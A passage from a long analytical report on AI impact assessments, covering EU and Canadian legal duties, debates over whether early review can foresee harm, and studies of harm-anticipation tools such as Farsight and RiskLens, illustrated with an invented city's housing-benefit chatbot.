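| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |
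| Microsoft | Its own teams | Before development | Internal reviewers | Restrictions, or advice not to proceed |
| Anthropic and OpenAI conditions | Their customers | Throughout use | No document required | Possible loss of access |

None of the laws in the table requires a team to finish an assessment during problem definition. An assessment required "before deployment" can be done the week before launch, after the council has paid the contractor and announced the date. By then, officials can still add a warning or a telephone number, but they are unlikely to reconsider whether a progress page would serve residents better.

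In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, including during design, and must prepare technical documentation. A city that has a high-risk chatbot built under its own name would have to meet these duties as well as carry out the deployer's assessment.

### The housing-benefit chatbot in the EU and Canada

In the first case, the invented city is in the EU and plans to launch in spring 2027. The design in its problem statement probably doesn't require a fundamental rights impact assessment, at launch or later. The city must tell residents that they are talking to a chatbot. It must also check whether the conversations require a data protection assessment, which is likely if residents describe their debts, health or family circumstances.

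If the city added a feature that estimated each resident's entitlement, the chatbot would probably be high-risk. If the city launched the feature in spring 2027 and made no significant design changes after 2 December 2027, it would have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If the launch were delayed to January 2028, the city would have to complete the Article 27 assessment before first using the feature, and meet the provider's duties too. The city should plan for the January 2028 launch, because software projects are often late.

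In Canada, the federal directive would not bind a city, though provincial law might impose its own duties. A federal department running the same chatbot would have to follow the directive if the chatbot supported a decision. The directive would probably not cover a chatbot that only explained published rules, but it would cover one that collected a claimant's details and passed a recommendation to an officer. The department would then have to publish its answers and its impact level.

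The chatbot that the city actually plans therefore does not need the main algorithmic assessment in either place, for much the same reason: an officer decides the claim, and the chatbot does not contribute to the decision. This leaves out residents who act on a wrong answer and never submit a claim for an officer to decide. The city could cover them by voluntarily completing the Commission's draft template while it is still choosing a design, and by also asking what need the chatbot serves and what else would meet it, two questions that the template's legal basis leaves out.

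## Arguments about what early review can foresee

Teams that review a project during problem definition mostly do so by choice, and the effort is worthwhile only if they can learn enough from a plan to improve it. Supporters of early review stress that a plan is easy to change, while critics answer that nobody knows yet which changes to make.

### The case for reviewing a plan

A model that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs would be harmful however well engineers built it. Data & Society's report *Assembling Accountability* argues that facial recognition can also do harm even when it is accurate, because it can discourage people from joining a protest. Similarly, if a landlord used an LLM to search tenants' emails for likely troublemakers, greater accuracy could make the tool more harmful, and a reviewer could see this from a one-sentence description.

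Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, argue that most work on responsible AI comes too late to deal with such ideas, because it helps teams audit, document or correct a system whose purpose they have already chosen. Jung and colleagues also report that researchers have often found it infeasible to fix ethical problems once a model is trained and in use.

That second claim needs adjusting for LLM applications. The invented city does not train its model, and it could rewrite the chatbot's instructions in an afternoon. New instructions could stop the chatbot from answering questions about evictions, but could not turn it into a page that shows the progress of a claim, which many residents need more than they need a chatbot.

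These arguments show that reviewers can recognise some bad ideas on paper, but not how many, because the best-known examples come from projects that had already failed. Jung and colleagues cite a failure rate of about 85% for AI projects, but this includes projects that cost too much or attracted no users, so it does not measure how many were harmful or how many a reviewer could have recognised as harmful.

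Jung and colleagues also tried out a form of early review. They wanted a team to be able to compare 10 to 20 ideas in no more than two hours, considering technical, financial and ethical risks and whether people would use the result. The professionals who took part were willing to weigh ethical risks alongside commercial ones and could agree on which ideas combined low risk with high benefit. The study covered how people chose ideas, so it cannot show whether the chosen ideas would have been safer in use.

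### Do late changes cost more?

Many software engineers believe that a mistake costs far more to fix late in a project than early. The usual source is Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which used data from large systems built in the 1970s at companies including IBM and Bell Labs. Boehm found that the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before delivery in large projects, but less steeply in small ones.

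The belief that delayed issues are harder to resolve is stronger than the evidence for it. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that nearly every citation for the effect led back to Boehm's book or related work. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only one used real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

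Menzies and colleagues examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their working time to the minute. They estimated the time per fix by dividing the time spent on a task, such as an inspection or a test, by the number of defects it dealt with. A design mistake took a median of 11 minutes to fix in a design review and 13 in system testing. A requirements mistake took 13 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in system testing. Almost none of the increases were statistically significant. The exception was planning mistakes, which took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in a requirements review.

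The times varied so widely that a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed, but hardly a hundredfold one. The sample also favoured quick late fixes, because all the projects followed a method designed to reduce risk early, most were small, and the data stopped at delivery. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported that fixes after delivery cost more than 100 times as much as early ones in large projects, although they did not publish their data.

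A more serious limitation for up-front review is that these studies defined a defect as anything developers had to change to make the product correct. A chatbot that works as intended but meets the wrong need might have no defects by that definition. The logs also recorded developers' time, but much of the burden of a late change falls on other people.

For example, suppose a developer in the invented city needs two hours to make the chatbot reply to urgent questions with a fixed text, whether before launch or six months after it. Under the earlier assumptions, if the developer waits, the chatbot's own answers to urgent questions would cause about 12 missed payments or deadlines a month, or 72 in six months.

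Commitments can also make a late change expensive. By launch, the city may have signed a three-year contract and moved half its call-centre staff to other work. The case for early review is therefore stronger for choices about purpose, contracts and staffing than for prompt wording, though Boehm's curve is a poor argument for reviewing either early.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why these conditions tend to conflict. The effects become clear only as people use the technology, expand it and build it into social and economic life. By then, too much may depend on it for anyone to change it easily.

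In the invented city, officials could cancel the chatbot at the planning stage for almost nothing, but they would not know how many residents would think that telling the chatbot about a new job counted as officially reporting it. Two years later they would have a file of complaints as evidence, but they might also have closed the telephone line, so switching off the chatbot would leave residents with nowhere to ask.

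*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies assumptions about time, knowledge and power behind the dilemma and questions whether they still hold. All three hold less well for a single application than for a whole technology. A city can try a chatbot with 200 residents while it is still free to withdraw. It can learn from New York's chatbot before launching its own. It can also take down a web page, though it cannot control what the supplier does to the model. The dilemma is more serious for applications without close precedents. When companion chatbots were new, for instance, nobody could have observed how several years of daily conversation with one affected people.

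Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, report a related argument that systems should be assessed after launch because the effects people are least able to predict are likely to be the most important to observe. That seems too strong for a benefits chatbot, where a wrong appeal deadline is both serious and easy to predict. But if reviewers do their job well, predictable harms will become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining harms will be unexpected. A surprising incident is therefore weak evidence that the review was useless.

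### Five abstraction traps

Programmers often describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out its surroundings. This practice, called abstraction, makes complicated software manageable. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that it also misleads people about fairness, which depends on those surroundings. They describe five traps, mostly with examples from courts and hiring, and suggest first asking whether to build anything.

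The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. The invented city came close to this mistake when its manager asked for a chatbot before anyone had studied the enquiries. For residents who cannot understand the council's letters, the best solution may be to rewrite the letters more clearly.

People also change their behaviour when a new system arrives, and a team that ignores this falls into the ripple effect trap. Selbst and colleagues point out that defendants might answer a risk questionnaire dishonestly if they can guess which answers count against them. In the invented city, residents might discover that typing "eviction" gets them through to a person. If residents did this for 5% of the 18,000 less urgent questions, staff would receive 900 extra conversations a month on top of the 2,000 urgent ones, and tenants who really faced eviction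 would wait longer.

The formalism trap is to treat a mathematical measure as the whole of fairness. Fairness also depends on procedure, context and people's ability to dispute what counts as fair. The chatbot could have the same error rate in every language and still give a resident the wrong date, causing her to miss an appeal deadline. If the council then refuses to hear her appeal, equal error rates don't help her. A rule that the council will accept late appeals caused by its own chatbot would do more for fairness, and the team could propose one before writing any code.

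A system that is fair in one place may be unfair in another, a problem Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French lighting equipment that failed in West Africa because its designers had not considered how villagers would share generators and pay for electricity. An LLM application is even easier to move. A neighbouring council could copy the invented city's instructions in a minute, but if it had no evening staff, the application could send urgent cases to a telephone that nobody answered.

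The framing trap is examining too small a part of the system. A court's software may come with a guarantee of equal treatment, but the guarantee can fail if judges follow its recommendations only some of the time. Staff who check a chatbot's drafts can also make treatment unequal. Suppose a test of the model alone finds the same error rate, 8%, in its English and Somali drafts. If staff catch 80% of the errors in English but only 30% in Somali, residents receive wrong answers 1.6% of the time in English and 5.6% in Somali.

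The traps are a strong objection to reviews that rely only on a technical description, but a weaker one to early review in general, because Selbst and colleagues recommend studying the setting before building. A call-centre worker might well predict that residents would learn to type "eviction". But nobody could know beforehand whether 5% or 50% would do it, and the city needs that number to decide how many staff to hire.

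### Many uses and changing models

A general-purpose model is harder to review because people can ask it almost anything. If the invented city listed 20 household situations, six languages and five kinds of question, it would have 600 combinations, not counting conversations that moved to other subjects. Reviewers could not discuss each one, and the combination that caused trouble might not be on the list.

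Later uses of a system are just as hard to list in advance. Watkins and colleagues give the example of credit scores, which lenders developed to judge financial risk but others now use to assess housing applications and set insurance premiums. Reviewers of the original scores could have carefully considered the effects on borrowers without anticipating the effects on tenants.

Narrowing the application only partly helps with both problems, because the city cannot control what residents type. The model could still fail to recognise a question about eviction that doesn't use the word.

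Even a narrow application can change after the review. Watkins and colleagues observe that continual updates change which effects an assessor can see, and rapid development makes it hard to keep a system unchanged long enough to assess it.

If the supplier replaces the model, the city needs a new estimate of performance, but the rest of the review still applies. The appeal deadline, the number of children in a household and how little money tenants have to spare don't depend on the model, so the city's findings about residents may hold for years. This is a reason to devote most of an up-front review to the need for the application and the setting where it will be used.

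### Who decides what counts as an impact

Reviewers can also foresee a harm but record it in a way that hides what matters. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) distinguish harms, which people suffer, from impacts, which organisations define and measure in order to act on them. Impacts are proxies for harms, and the people who write an assessment help choose those proxies. An environmental assessment, for example, might measure pollution in a river but not the illness or lost enjoyment it causes.

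Metcalf and colleagues' most troubling example is a human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 about its role in Myanmar. Critics had accused the company of playing a key part in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. Metcalf and colleagues found that the assessment listed effects on rights such as security and privacy but did not mention the refugee crisis. One entry under security was that accounts used to incite violence "may not be identified and removed". This accurately described a failure in moderation but was far removed from what happened to the people who fled.

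The Myanmar assessment came after the violence, so it is evidence about how organisations describe harm rather than how well they foresee it. Facebook removed accounts linked to the military partly because of the assessment and partly because of public pressure, but it decided for itself which findings to act on. Metcalf and colleagues argue that real accountability requires someone outside the organisation who can demand changes. Otherwise the organisation may gradually start deciding for itself what counts as an adequate assessment.

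The invented city could overlook harm if it used an ordinary performance measure, such as the percentage of wrong answers. That rate was 4.9% for the chatbot that answered everything. If the city then invited questions about office opening hours and received 10,000 easy ones, the rate would fall to 3.3%, but residents would still miss 49 payments or deadlines a month.

The city could still measure harm directly by counting missed payments, although that is slower than marking answers. Metcalf and colleagues recommend keeping measured impacts as close as possible to actual harms and involving the affected communities.

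### Ways to keep the decision open

Supporters of early review can accept much of this criticism and still defend a more modest version of it. The team would review the plan, limit what the application does, try it with a few people and agree in advance when to stop. Collingridge also looked for ways to keep technologies controllable, so this response to his dilemma is partly in line with his own.

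Reviews work better when they are tied to decisions rather than dates, because an annual review might come ten months after the supplier replaced the model. The invented city could repeat its review before signing a contract, before a pilot, before opening the chatbot to everyone, and whenever the model or the purpose changes.

A small pilot can expose common problems, including some of the ripple effects that Selbst and colleagues describe, but it is much less likely to expose rare ones. In a pilot of 500 questions, the chatbot that answered everything would probably give about 25 wrong answers, which officers could find by checking the transcripts. But only about one question in 408 would lead to a missed payment or deadline, so the pilot would have a 29% chance of producing no such cases. The city would need about 1,220 questions for a 95% chance of at least one, and would have to follow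 residents long enough to notice it.

The city has already written conditions for not building, and it can also write one for stopping. It could decide that the narrower chatbot will stop writing answers the day after an officer finds more than ten wrong answers in a random sample of 200. If the true error rate were 8%, as the team assumed for questions about the rules, the sample would meet this condition about 93% of the time. The city must also keep enough telephone staff to take over, because otherwise officials would be under great pressure to reinterpret the number of wrong answers.

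All of this costs money, and a pilot still exposes some residents to mistakes. If a pilot reveals a harm that the written review missed, the reviewers deserve credit for arranging the pilot but not for foreseeing the harm.

### What each position predicts

Several of these positions could be right at once. For example, reviewers might foresee most of the harms caused by wrong answers but few of those caused by changes in how staff behave. The table lists what to expect if each position is right, and what evidence would count against it.

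| Position | Expected evidence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can recognise many bad plans on paper | People who see only a description name serious harms specifically | They write mostly general warnings, or miss the harms that later occur |
| Changing course is easiest before commitment | Teams redesign or drop ideas more often before signing contracts than after | Teams rarely change course at either point, or change just as easily later |
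| Important effects become known only in use | Trials and launches reveal serious harms that even careful reviews missed | Most later harms were already on the reviewers' lists |
| Technical descriptions leave out the setting | Missed harms often involve staff, procedures or people's reactions, and those who know the setting foresee more of them | Knowledge of the setting makes little difference |
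| Broad uses and new models weaken a review | Reviews of narrow applications are more accurate and stay accurate for longer | Neither breadth nor age makes much difference |
| Organisations define impacts in ways that drift from harms | Assessments emphasise what is easy to measure or report, while affected people describe other losses | Assessments and affected people describe much the same harms |
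| Repeated review and pilots make up for limited foresight | Pilots lead to changes, and teams obey their stopping conditions | Teams find problems and launch anyway |

An unforeseen harm is consistent with both Collingridge's dilemma and a careless review. One way to tell which explanation fits is to give the original plan to people who do not know what happened and ask them what could go wrong. If many of them name the harm, the team could probably have foreseen it too. If almost none do, even a much longer meeting might not have identified it.

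## Experiments on how well people foresee harm

In most experiments, researchers give people a short description of an AI system, ask what could go wrong, and count or grade the answers. This can show whether a tool or a form helps people think of more harms, but not whether those harms are the ones that later matter. To test foresight directly, researchers would have to give people a plan, record the harms they predict, and wait to see which ones occur.

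### Lists of harms before and after using Farsight

People who build applications by writing prompts may not think about harm. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) first interviewed ten such people at Google. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI typically considered harms while writing a prompt, but three of the four with that expertise did.

The researchers' tool, Farsight, appears beside the prompt as someone writes it. It finds news stories about past AI incidents that resemble the planned application, and a language model suggests possible uses, the people affected and the harms they might suffer. Users can edit and extend these suggestions in a branching diagram. Farsight Lite is a version without the diagram.

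Wang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts. Each participant had up to ten minutes to list the harms that an email summariser might cause, saying who would suffer and how. Next, they had up to 25 minutes to list the harms of a tool for detecting toxic text, with the help of Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide. Fourteen people used each aid, assigned largely at random. The guide combined Microsoft's advice on anticipating harm with the 2022 taxonomy that sorts harms into five kinds. Finally, participants had up to ten minutes to list the harms of an article summariser without help.

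On average, people who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and people who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more. People who had used the written guide named 0.14 fewer, which is effectively no change. They had as much practice as the others, so practice alone does not explain the gains.

It is less clear which version of Farsight is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the full version was more effective on every measure, but the averages for the unaided lists do not fit that conclusion. With only 14 people in each group, the difference of 0.58 harms could easily be due to chance.

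Twenty-eight of the participants also used a second aid to examine a mathematics tutor. Lists made with either version of Farsight contained about four more harms than lists made with the guide. However, the Farsight lists included harms that the language model wrote and participants only approved, so they are weaker evidence about people's own foresight.

The way participants looked for harm also changed. At first, most started from a technical fault, such as a wrong summary, and asked what damage it could do. After using any of the three aids, more of them started from a person using the product for some purpose. The guide therefore changed people's approach even though it didn't help them find more harms. Farsight did the most to get people to consider those who never use a product, and harms that lead to further harms. For example, when Farsight suggested that an employer might use the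 toxicity detector to screen job applicants, one participant worked out that unfair rejections could also undermine the employer's efforts to diversify its workforce.

These gains may not last. The final task came immediately after the aided one and closely resembled the first task. A reviewer in the invented city would have to remember the lesson months later and apply it to housing benefit. Also, all the participants worked at one technology company, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a benefits officer or a tenant would do.

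### What the extra harms are worth

To judge whether the additional harms were worth knowing about, Wang and colleagues had seven people with experience in responsible AI rate all 989 harms that the participants had listed. Four of the raters had co-written the paper. Three raters scored each harm on four-point scales for likelihood and severity, without knowing which aid the participant had used.

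The average scores for likelihood and severity did not change significantly after people used any of the aids. Wang and colleagues infer that Farsight helped people find more harms of the same quality. But this inference is weak because the raters barely agreed with one another.

Their agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which counts close scores as partial agreement. A value of 0 means two raters agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation. This harm received likelihood scores of 1, 4 and 3, and severity scores of 1, 3 and 4.

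Disagreement between the raters could have hidden a real change in the quality of the harms, so the unchanged scores do not show that quality stayed the same. The number of harms that people named is unaffected. If kappa is treated as a rough measure of how reliable one rating is, the average of three likelihood ratings has a reliability of 3 × 0.14 / (1 + 2 × 0.14), or about 0.33. Roughly two-thirds of the variation in the harms' likelihood scores would then reflect who rated them, as would about 77% of the variation in severity scores. Averaging over a participant's whole list removes some of this noise, but each list contained only about six harms.

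Farsight could therefore have improved people's lists or padded them with trivial harms, and the ratings might have missed either effect. The evidence supports only the claim that people named more harms, and nobody knows whether the additional ones were as important as the rest.

Wang and colleagues argue that some disagreement is inherent, because people's backgrounds shape what they regard as harmful. Someone who knows how journalists use summaries might see a danger that others miss. This explains disagreement about severity, which depends partly on values, better than it explains disagreement about likelihood. How often journalists publish an article summariser's mistakes is a matter of fact, and a record of what they published could show which rater was closest.

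A team can run into the same problem when it scores its own risks. In the invented city, for example, one official might give a wrong appeal deadline a likelihood of 2 out of 4, while another gives it 4. Averaging these to 3 would hide a disagreement that evidence could help settle. Officials already know that 10% of the city's enquiries involve an appeal, arrears or eviction, and they could test a model on past questions about deadlines to see how often its answers are wrong.

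Some of Farsight's suggestions were also far-fetched, such as scammers using a mathematics tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. One participant defended even wrong suggestions because they widened the search, while others found them unrealistic. A long list can also burden readers. One participant felt anxious after learning about misuse that they could do little to prevent, and another worried that people have a limited "empathy quota" that such warnings might use up. Farsight did not suggest remedies, although several participants thought of some themselves, such as letting people appeal when software removes their posts.

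### Using past incidents as prompts

Participants in the Farsight study rated its news stories lower than its other features, and some found the stories irrelevant to their own application. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system designed to find more relevant cases. It compares a planned product with 2,034 recorded incidents and shows the user the closest matches, based on the wording of the descriptions and on features such as the type of technology, the field, the users and the scale. A language model then explains how each failure might recur in the new product and suggests precautions.

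In a test of RiskLens, 21 graduate students and researchers familiar with AI each chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of their plan for assessing its risks. They then explored the matching incidents and revised the diagram. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including clarity, feasibility and completeness. One participant said that their judgement had been "just like a gut feeling" until they read the incidents and could give reasons for it.

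The study had no comparison group, so these ratings cannot show that RiskLens caused the improvement. Most people would expect a plan to be better after another hour of work, with or without a tool. No one independent rated the plans either. The participants may have learned to justify their existing opinions more confidently without finding risks they had missed.

Tang and colleagues also tested how RiskLens ranks incidents, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o compared incidents chosen by RiskLens with incidents chosen only for similar wording, and rated the RiskLens choice better in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For an email marketing product, for example, RiskLens found an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler method found one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

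That example is persuasive, but the percentage is partly circular, because Tang and colleagues had trained RiskLens to predict GPT-4o's ratings of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. GPT-4o's preference for RiskLens therefore showed in part that the training had worked. As a check, one author judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified the judgements. These matched GPT-4o's 86% of the time, so its preferences were not arbitrary, although people outside the project might have judged differently.

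RiskLens did nearly as well on products from the following 20 months, winning 128 of 150 comparisons (85.3%). This is a reasonable test of whether the ranking still works on newer products, but it doesn't test prediction, because nobody checked whether those products later caused the kinds of harm RiskLens had matched to them.

The participants' complaints may be more useful to a review team than these percentages. They said a past failure can involve the same technology and still not be relevant. One said that an incident about using data without consent is less relevant to a company that has already obtained consent. Others wanted to know about the country's laws, the vulnerable people affected and the safeguards already in place. Tang and colleagues added 13 such features and retrained the system, which then won 91.4% of its comparisons, up from 86.2%. But they had changed GPT-4o's instructions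 to reward the same considerations, so the increase does not show that the new version was better by the original standard.

A related experiment measured how people used information about risk and what they thought of it. The researchers had GPT-4o write risk reports based on the documentation of similar models and on recorded incidents. They asked 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts. Participants then read about a relevant incident and either the generated reports or the risk sections of the models' ordinary documentation, and could change their choice. Each person used both kinds of material, on different pairs of models.

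Developers who read the generated reports named more risks and more remedies when they explained their choice. They also changed their minds slightly more often, in 82% of cases compared with 76% after reading the ordinary documentation. But the researchers had deliberately picked models of similar merit, so a change of mind was not necessarily an improvement.

The three evaluators in this experiment agreed closely on how many risks each explanation contained, with a kappa of 0.82. Farsight's raters had a much harder job, because it is harder to agree on how likely a risk is than on whether someone has mentioned it. A study can therefore have reliable scores without showing whether people's predictions were accurate.

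### Questions that steer the answers

Like stories about the past, the wording of a form may affect which harms people notice. In an early classroom study, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students complete one of three real assessment forms, from Microsoft, the Canadian government or a US federal council. The students played roles such as product manager or user representative and assessed an imagined video chatbot, either for general use or for interviewing job applicants.

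Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Their new concerns often matched the questions on the form they had used. Five students who used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody who used the other forms did. Several who used the US form, the only one that asked about people under 18, began to worry about children. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, and every group used a form, so some students might have changed their minds after any discussion. The match is still a good reason to choose the questions carefully. The invented city's form should ask what happens if a resident believes that telling the chatbot about a new job counts as reporting it, because a general form probably won't.

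*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2025) describes a study in which 15 research interns at a technology company were given a new form for a week. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it. One intern had assumed that a project to assist blind people could do no harm, but thought of unintended consequences while filling in the form. On a five-point scale, the interns rated the form 4.07 on average for helping them identify negative effects and 3.67 for helping them prepare remedies. These ratings are the interns' opinions of the form, and the study did not check the harms themselves. Eight of the 15 did not agree that they would use the form again, partly because of its length.

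A form can also offer a fixed list of harms to choose from. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, gave 251 students short scenarios about AI systems for diagnosing disease or hiring staff. Each scenario described a bias in the system and placed the reader in a role, such as patient, job applicant or developer. The students first attended an hour's lecture on bias and harm, then chose up to two harms for each scenario they read.

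Participants' choices were mostly unsurprising. When a diagnostic model was too simple to work well for everyone, 80% of answers about the patient included damage to health or well-being. When a hiring system's developers had tested it on unrepresentative data, 72% of answers about the applicant included a lost opportunity. These answers show that people can match an obvious consequence to a problem someone has already described. In a real review, the team would first have to notice that the data was unrepresentative, which is usually harder.

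Tantalaki and colleagues also tested whether people chose different harms for different kinds of bias, with one test for each of the eight combinations of field and role. Only the test on harm to groups of patients was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and its p-value of 0.001 would remain significant after correcting for the eight tests. Four more p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.10. Chance alone would produce about one result below 0.10 on average, so there is probably some real pattern, but many of the possible answers had too few responses to show reliably which bias people associated with which harm.

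GPT-4 wrote the scenarios and then answered the same questions as the students, and the researchers combined its answers with the students'. One extra respondent would change the totals little, but the model was choosing consequences for situations it had described. The paper also gives the number of scenarios as 40 in one place and 15 in another, so it is hard to tell how many people's answers each percentage is based on.

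Some students selected violence facilitated by technology as a harm even when the scenario described none. Any checklist can have this problem, because someone who has to tick boxes may tick one that sounds serious, leaving the team with a recorded risk that nobody can explain. In the invented city, every ticked box should come with a sentence explaining how a resident would be harmed.

### Sorting good ideas from bad ones

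A reviewer can recognise that an idea is bad without identifying every harm it might cause. Jung and colleagues tested this judgement by having 15 professionals, in four teams, compare six ideas for AI in education. The participants included designers, engineers, data scientists and business strategists. All had at least two years' experience developing AI products, and they acted as colleagues at a fictional company. Each person rated an idea alone on 15 questions about its value, feasibility, cost and possible harm, and then the team placed it on a grid of risk and benefit.

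All four teams rated the same two ideas high in risk and low in benefit. One would evaluate teachers from classroom video, test results and students' opinions. The other would watch pupils' faces, eyes and posture during exams for signs of cheating. The teams generally favoured a career adviser and an assistant for beginners in programming, though they saw problems with these too. They worried, for example, that past employment data might lead the career adviser to recommend different jobs to people of different races.

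Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing what people foresee with what actually happens, because the researchers used a database of AI incidents to devise the high-risk ideas. The professionals recognised the danger from a one-page description, but the test was probably easy. According to its description, the teacher-evaluation system would help school districts lay off teachers who performed badly, and many people would object to that before reading about the technology. A real team might describe the purpose of such a system as "supporting professional development".

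The teams may have agreed with each other more than Farsight's raters did because the tasks were very different. The teams discussed a few contrasting ideas and then placed them in broad categories, whereas the raters scored hundreds of individual harms separately. People may find it easier to agree on which of two ideas is worse than on how likely a particular harm is. Discussion can also produce agreement because people defer to a confident colleague, although the team members first rated each idea alone, which at least required them to form their own opinion.

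The teams quickly agreed about risk but argued much longer about benefit, often asking who would receive it. Automatic essay marking, for instance, might save teachers time, but the schools would pay for it. Participants also tried to improve the ideas they were sorting. One suggested that the essay marker should show teachers comparable essays and let them do the scoring. Participants were surprised that the exercise had no separate question about legal restrictions, which they considered as important as the other risks.

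The decisions were about a fictional company's products, so nobody lost anything when participants refused an idea. Most participants said they had little influence over which new products their own employers built. Those who took part in these decisions reported that board members or investors often overruled them. The experiment shows that experienced people can reject a bad idea when someone asks them to, in conditions that make rejection unusually easy.

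### Premortems and stories set in the future

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. It is partly meant to let people criticise a plan that everyone else seems to support. In the invented city, the manager might say, "It is a year after launch, and we have had to withdraw the chatbot. What happened?" A call-centre worker who had kept quiet about the chatbot's urgent line might then explain that nobody was available to answer it in the evening.

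The premortem makes sense, but less evidence supports it than its popularity suggests. Klein cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Their experiments examined the explanations people gave, not whether those explanations were correct. They also found that whether people treated the event as certain mattered more than whether they imagined it in the past or the future. This supports telling a team that its project has definitely failed, but doesn't show how many real causes of failure the team will find.

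In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. Lower confidence helps if people are too sure of a poor plan, but a method that made people doubt every plan equally would not help them choose between plans. Neither experiment involved AI.

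A team can also ask people to write stories about how harm might unfold. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) used this method to explore how generative AI could affect the news. The 119 participants in the EU were news consumers, content creators or technology developers. Each wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, with a main character from their own group and a plot that led to harm.

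Stories are useful because they need a sequence of events. A list can simply include "The chatbot gives a wrong deadline", but someone writing a story has to explain why the resident believed it, what she did next and why nobody corrected her. The city could intervene at any of these steps. But a vivid story can also make an unlikely event seem probable. Kieslich and colleagues asked for stories that were creative, specific, believable and plausible, and paid a bonus for those they judged best, but they did not intend the stories as predictions. The stories are set in about 2028, so someone could soon compare them with what has happened to the news.

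### What the experiments measured

The studies differ a good deal in their participants and comparisons, but few had an independent judge of the results.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main measure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 42 people at Google | Farsight, Farsight Lite and a written guide | Number of harms; their likelihood and severity | Seven people, including four authors |
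| Tang and colleagues, user study | 21 students and researchers | Before and after, with no control group | Quality of their own plans | The participants |
| Tang and colleagues, ranking test | None | Incidents matched only by their wording | Relevance of the incident | GPT-4o, with a check by authors |
| Tantalaki and colleagues | 251 students | Different kinds of bias | Harms chosen from a list | None; the researchers counted the choices, including GPT-4's |
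| Jung and colleagues | 15 professionals | Six ideas, four teams | Position on a grid of risk and benefit | The teams |
| Johnson and Heidari | 38 students | Three forms, before and after | Changes in their concerns | The researchers, who sorted the answers |
| Deng and colleagues | 15 interns | None | Opinions of the form | The participants |

Farsight provides the best evidence that a tool can lead people to name more harms. Jung and colleagues provide some evidence that professionals can recognise very risky ideas. No study in the table followed a product to see whether the named harms occurred, or whether a team changed a real design because of them.

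Counting the harms a reviewer names could be a misleading substitute for comparing them with the harms that occur. Suppose five serious harms occur in the invented city after launch. One reviewer had named 12 possible harms, including two of the five, and another had named six, including four of the five. The first reviewer would score twice as high in an experiment that counted harms, but foresaw half as many of the ones that occurred. The second also gave the team fewer false alarms to investigate.

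A better experiment could give people the plans for real products without telling them what happened later. Researchers would remove the names from the plans and finalize the list of later harms before reading anyone's predictions. They would need to include products with no known harms, because otherwise participants could score well by predicting harm for every product. They would also need to give no credit for general warnings that a product may be inaccurate.

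If a tool uses a language model, the model's training data may include news stories about a product's failure. The model could then appear to predict the failure when it is only repeating what was in those stories. Removing the product's name may not prevent this if the details are distinctive. The researchers would need to use products whose failures became public after the model's training ended, or record the model's predictions before a product launches and wait to see what happens.

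To test whether foresight affects a design, the researchers could give half of a group of teams a careful list of harms during planning, then compare what the two halves built.

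## Written risks compared with recorded incidents

An experiment of that kind would take years, but developers and companies have already published many warnings about their AI systems, and journalists and researchers have recorded thousands of incidents. Comparing the warnings with the incidents is a rough test of up-front review, because the people who wrote the warnings were not reviewing a plan for an application. But the comparison involves real systems and real harm, which most of the experiments lacked.

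### How a harm becomes a recorded incident

Researchers usually take incidents from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's incident monitor. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the database's editors rely mainly on news stories, legal claims and other public information. A harm therefore enters the database only if it becomes public and someone connects it with AI.

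Many of the harms in the invented city would meet neither condition. If the chatbot caused 49 missed payments or deadlines a month, most of the affected residents would probably blame themselves or the council, and no newspaper would report the individual cases. If the chatbot insulted the mayor, the incident could be in the database within a week, even if nobody lost money.

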